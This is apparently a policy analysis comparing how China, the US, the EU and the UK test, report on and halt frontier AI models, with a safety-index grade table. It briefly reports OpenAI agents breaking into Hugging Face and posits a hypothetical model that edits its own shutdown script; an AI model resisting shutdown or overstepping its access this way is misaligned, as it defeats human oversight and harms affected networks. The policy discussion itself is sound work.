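The NSA's test is even more secretive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had disclosed neither the document nor the start date. The text was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. China's CAC also keeps its testers' questions secret, but developers there can read the national standard and prepare.

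The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, according to AP. It tests models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological skills, studies how easily users can get past safeguards, and looks for signs that a model could evade control. In late 2024, it worked with its American counterpart to test Anthropic and OpenAI models before release, and published the results.

The institute has no statutory power to demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. It depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, much as CAICT does in China, and a developer that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating. The institute doesn't need that cooperation to test open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it tested without special access because anyone can download them.

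Some American laboratories have also given outsiders access. Anthropic said in October 2026 that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in November, and it can ask them to delay publication.

These assessors see far more than any outsider is known to see in a Chinese laboratory. Concordia AI's testers, for instance, could only send requests to DeepSeek's model. The Standard notes that China has not proposed embedding independent monitors in companies. But AP points out that the American companies can limit the evaluators' access or do without them. Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to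 CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Whether the authorities hear about incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under China's reporting rules, a company in Hugging Face's position might have had to report the break-in within four hours, as the operator of the affected network. It is unclear whether the duty would also have applied to OpenAI.

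SB 53 puts the duty on the developer, which makes more sense when the model itself is the danger. But the law mostly covers incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has occurred. CalMatters reports that supporters of stricter rules want a lower threshold, to cover more cases like this one.

The EU requires developers to report serious incidents, but this worked poorly at first. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of a break-in from a company's blog post. The Commission has since become more active. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

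### Stopping a release

Trump's order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for new models. But ten days after he signed it, the US Commerce Department took one of the world's most capable models off the market.

Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that officials worried users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5's cyber capabilities, so they told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. The department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

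So the US government can quickly stop a release when it wants to, but it was improvising with an export law. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, and no published standard defined how safe a model had to be.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It doesn't approve models in advance. It can first ask for information, then test the model itself if the answers are inadequate. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August, asking about security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

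By late November the Commission had reportedly gone no further than requesting information from frontier developers. An open letter that Uuk summarises warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories wanted the EU to build enough expertise to check claims about computing power and test results. That seems right, since the power to test a model is of little use without people who can do it well.

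California may go further. On 16 November a state report recommended letting officials halt a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could challenge the order in court, and the state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also recommends:

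- state standards that apply throughout a model's development
- tests by licensed auditors, whose full findings would go to regulators
- incident reports within 48 hours instead of 15 days
- power to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI

The last item would apply in the laboratory, before there is a product to file or recall. All of these need legislation, and lawmakers return on 7 December.

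The White House prefers voluntary measures. In autumn 2026 Trump announced an accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors and to stop their systems from unintentionally hacking others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. AP reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

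The maximum fines also differ greatly. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum would be €300 million. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and China's revised Cybersecurity Law allows about $1.5 million for serious violations, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). A large developer could easily pay the Californian or Chinese fine, but would care much more about China's power to suspend its service.

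### One model, released twice

Imagine that companies in Shanghai, San Francisco, Paris and London finish the same model on the same day. It took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. In the companies' own tests, it finds software flaws as well as a professional, gives beginners real help with growing a dangerous virus, and sometimes edits its own shutdown script. Each company wants to sell it first as a hosted service.

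In **Shanghai**, the company may need an ethics review before the project begins, but it files nothing while the model stays in the laboratory. The company goes through the filing process before launch, when officials could send the model back several times over its answers about history and then approve it without anyone asking about the virus.

In **San Francisco**, the company sends the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and publishes its framework and a report on the model. If the company has an agreement with CAISI, CAISI would probably test the model's biological and cyber capabilities. Nobody has to approve the launch, although the Commerce Department might intervene afterwards, as it did with Fable 5.

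The company in **Paris** has to tell the Commission that its model has passed the threshold. It must then reduce the risk from the virus and the shutdown problem. It doesn't need permission to launch either, but if it launches the model as it is, it breaks the law and could be fined or ordered to withdraw the model.

The company in London can launch its model without telling anyone, though it would be sensible to invite the AI Security Institute to test it first. If the company also wants customers in Paris, it has to meet the EU's requirements, because the AI Act covers foreign providers.

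Six months later, all four decide to publish the weights.

The company in Shanghai doesn't need another filing to offer the model for download. It would have to register the export with the commerce ministry, and under the draft rules a model of this size would also need a licence, normally granted automatically. SB 53 still applies to the company in San Francisco, but neither an export order nor the proposed emergency shutdown could recall copies already downloaded.

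The Paris company has the hardest decision. The AI Act exempts many open models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Filters on the company's servers may have been enough to make the hosted service acceptable, but they don't protect a downloaded copy. The company would have to remove the dangerous biological knowledge from the model or keep the weights private.

Once the model was released, the institute in London could download and test it without asking. It could then warn the public and the government about the virus, but it would be too late to prevent the release.

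### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on what they do. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, outside benchmarks and a survey. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and China's Zeng Yi, graded the areas they knew against fixed standards, and the institute averaged their grades.

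| Company | Home | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F | D- | F | D | F |
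| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F | F |

The three leading companies are far ahead of the Chinese ones, but Z.ai and Alibaba finished ahead of xAI and Mistral, so nationality clearly doesn't fully explain the ranking. Mistral came last even though France, where it is based, has the strictest rules of any home country in the table.

One objection is that the index rewards companies for publishing a lot in English, and the grades give this some support. Z.ai and Alibaba are just below OpenAI in "current harms", which relies heavily on outside benchmarks of how models behave, but they fail "risk assessment", which depends more on what companies disclose about their own tests. A Chinese developer may have run tests and shared the results only with a regulator, or not shared them at all.

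The indicators also favour Western companies. Companies get credit for reporting to a G7 process, signing the EU's code and joining the Seoul commitments. China is not in the G7, and the Chinese industry pledge is not among the indicators. The institute tried to correct for some of this by explaining Chinese regulation to the graders. It admits that it can't always tell poor transparency from poor practice.

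Language can't explain most of the gap, though. Mistral and xAI publish in English and still failed. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the survey, and the SemiAnalysis review found published safety results for 3.6% of Chinese model releases. For severe risks, disclosure is also part of good practice, because outsiders can't check a test they don't know about.

The grades are somewhat out of date. The reviewers marked down all three Chinese companies for having no published safety framework, but DeepSeek has since published a risk policy. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 also came too late to be considered. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, so even the leaders set a poor example for Chinese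 companies.

### Does China regulate more strictly?

China requires developers to submit public chatbot models to officials before release, which the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom do not require for any model. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) finished its rules, according to The Standard. The CAC also acts against large companies. Mills reports that in April 2026 it had local authorities sanction popular apps, including Jianying and Jimeng AI, for failing to label AI-generated content.

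The EU is stricter than China on catastrophic risks. It requires developers to assess dangers that China's filing test leaves out, and its fines are large enough to hurt them financially. California is also stricter than China about what happens inside laboratories. The EU's rules will matter less than they seem to if it never uses its powers, but unlike China's, they already give developers legal reasons to worry about dangers such as a virus.

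### Does China neglect catastrophic risk?

Chinese officials discuss catastrophic AI risks in both speeches and written guidance. TC260's Framework discusses human survival, and Xi has spoken about loss of control. Hindustan Times reports that Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". His executive order covers a narrower range of dangers than the Chinese guidance.

The claim is much more accurate about compulsory tests, but it also applies to the United States and the United Kingdom. China's more distinctive weakness is in voluntary testing. American and British government testers check whether unreleased models can help with weapons, and the leading American developers publish much of their own testing. Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT have the skills to do similar work in China, but there is little public evidence that they get access to Chinese developers' most capable models before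 release and with the safeguards removed.
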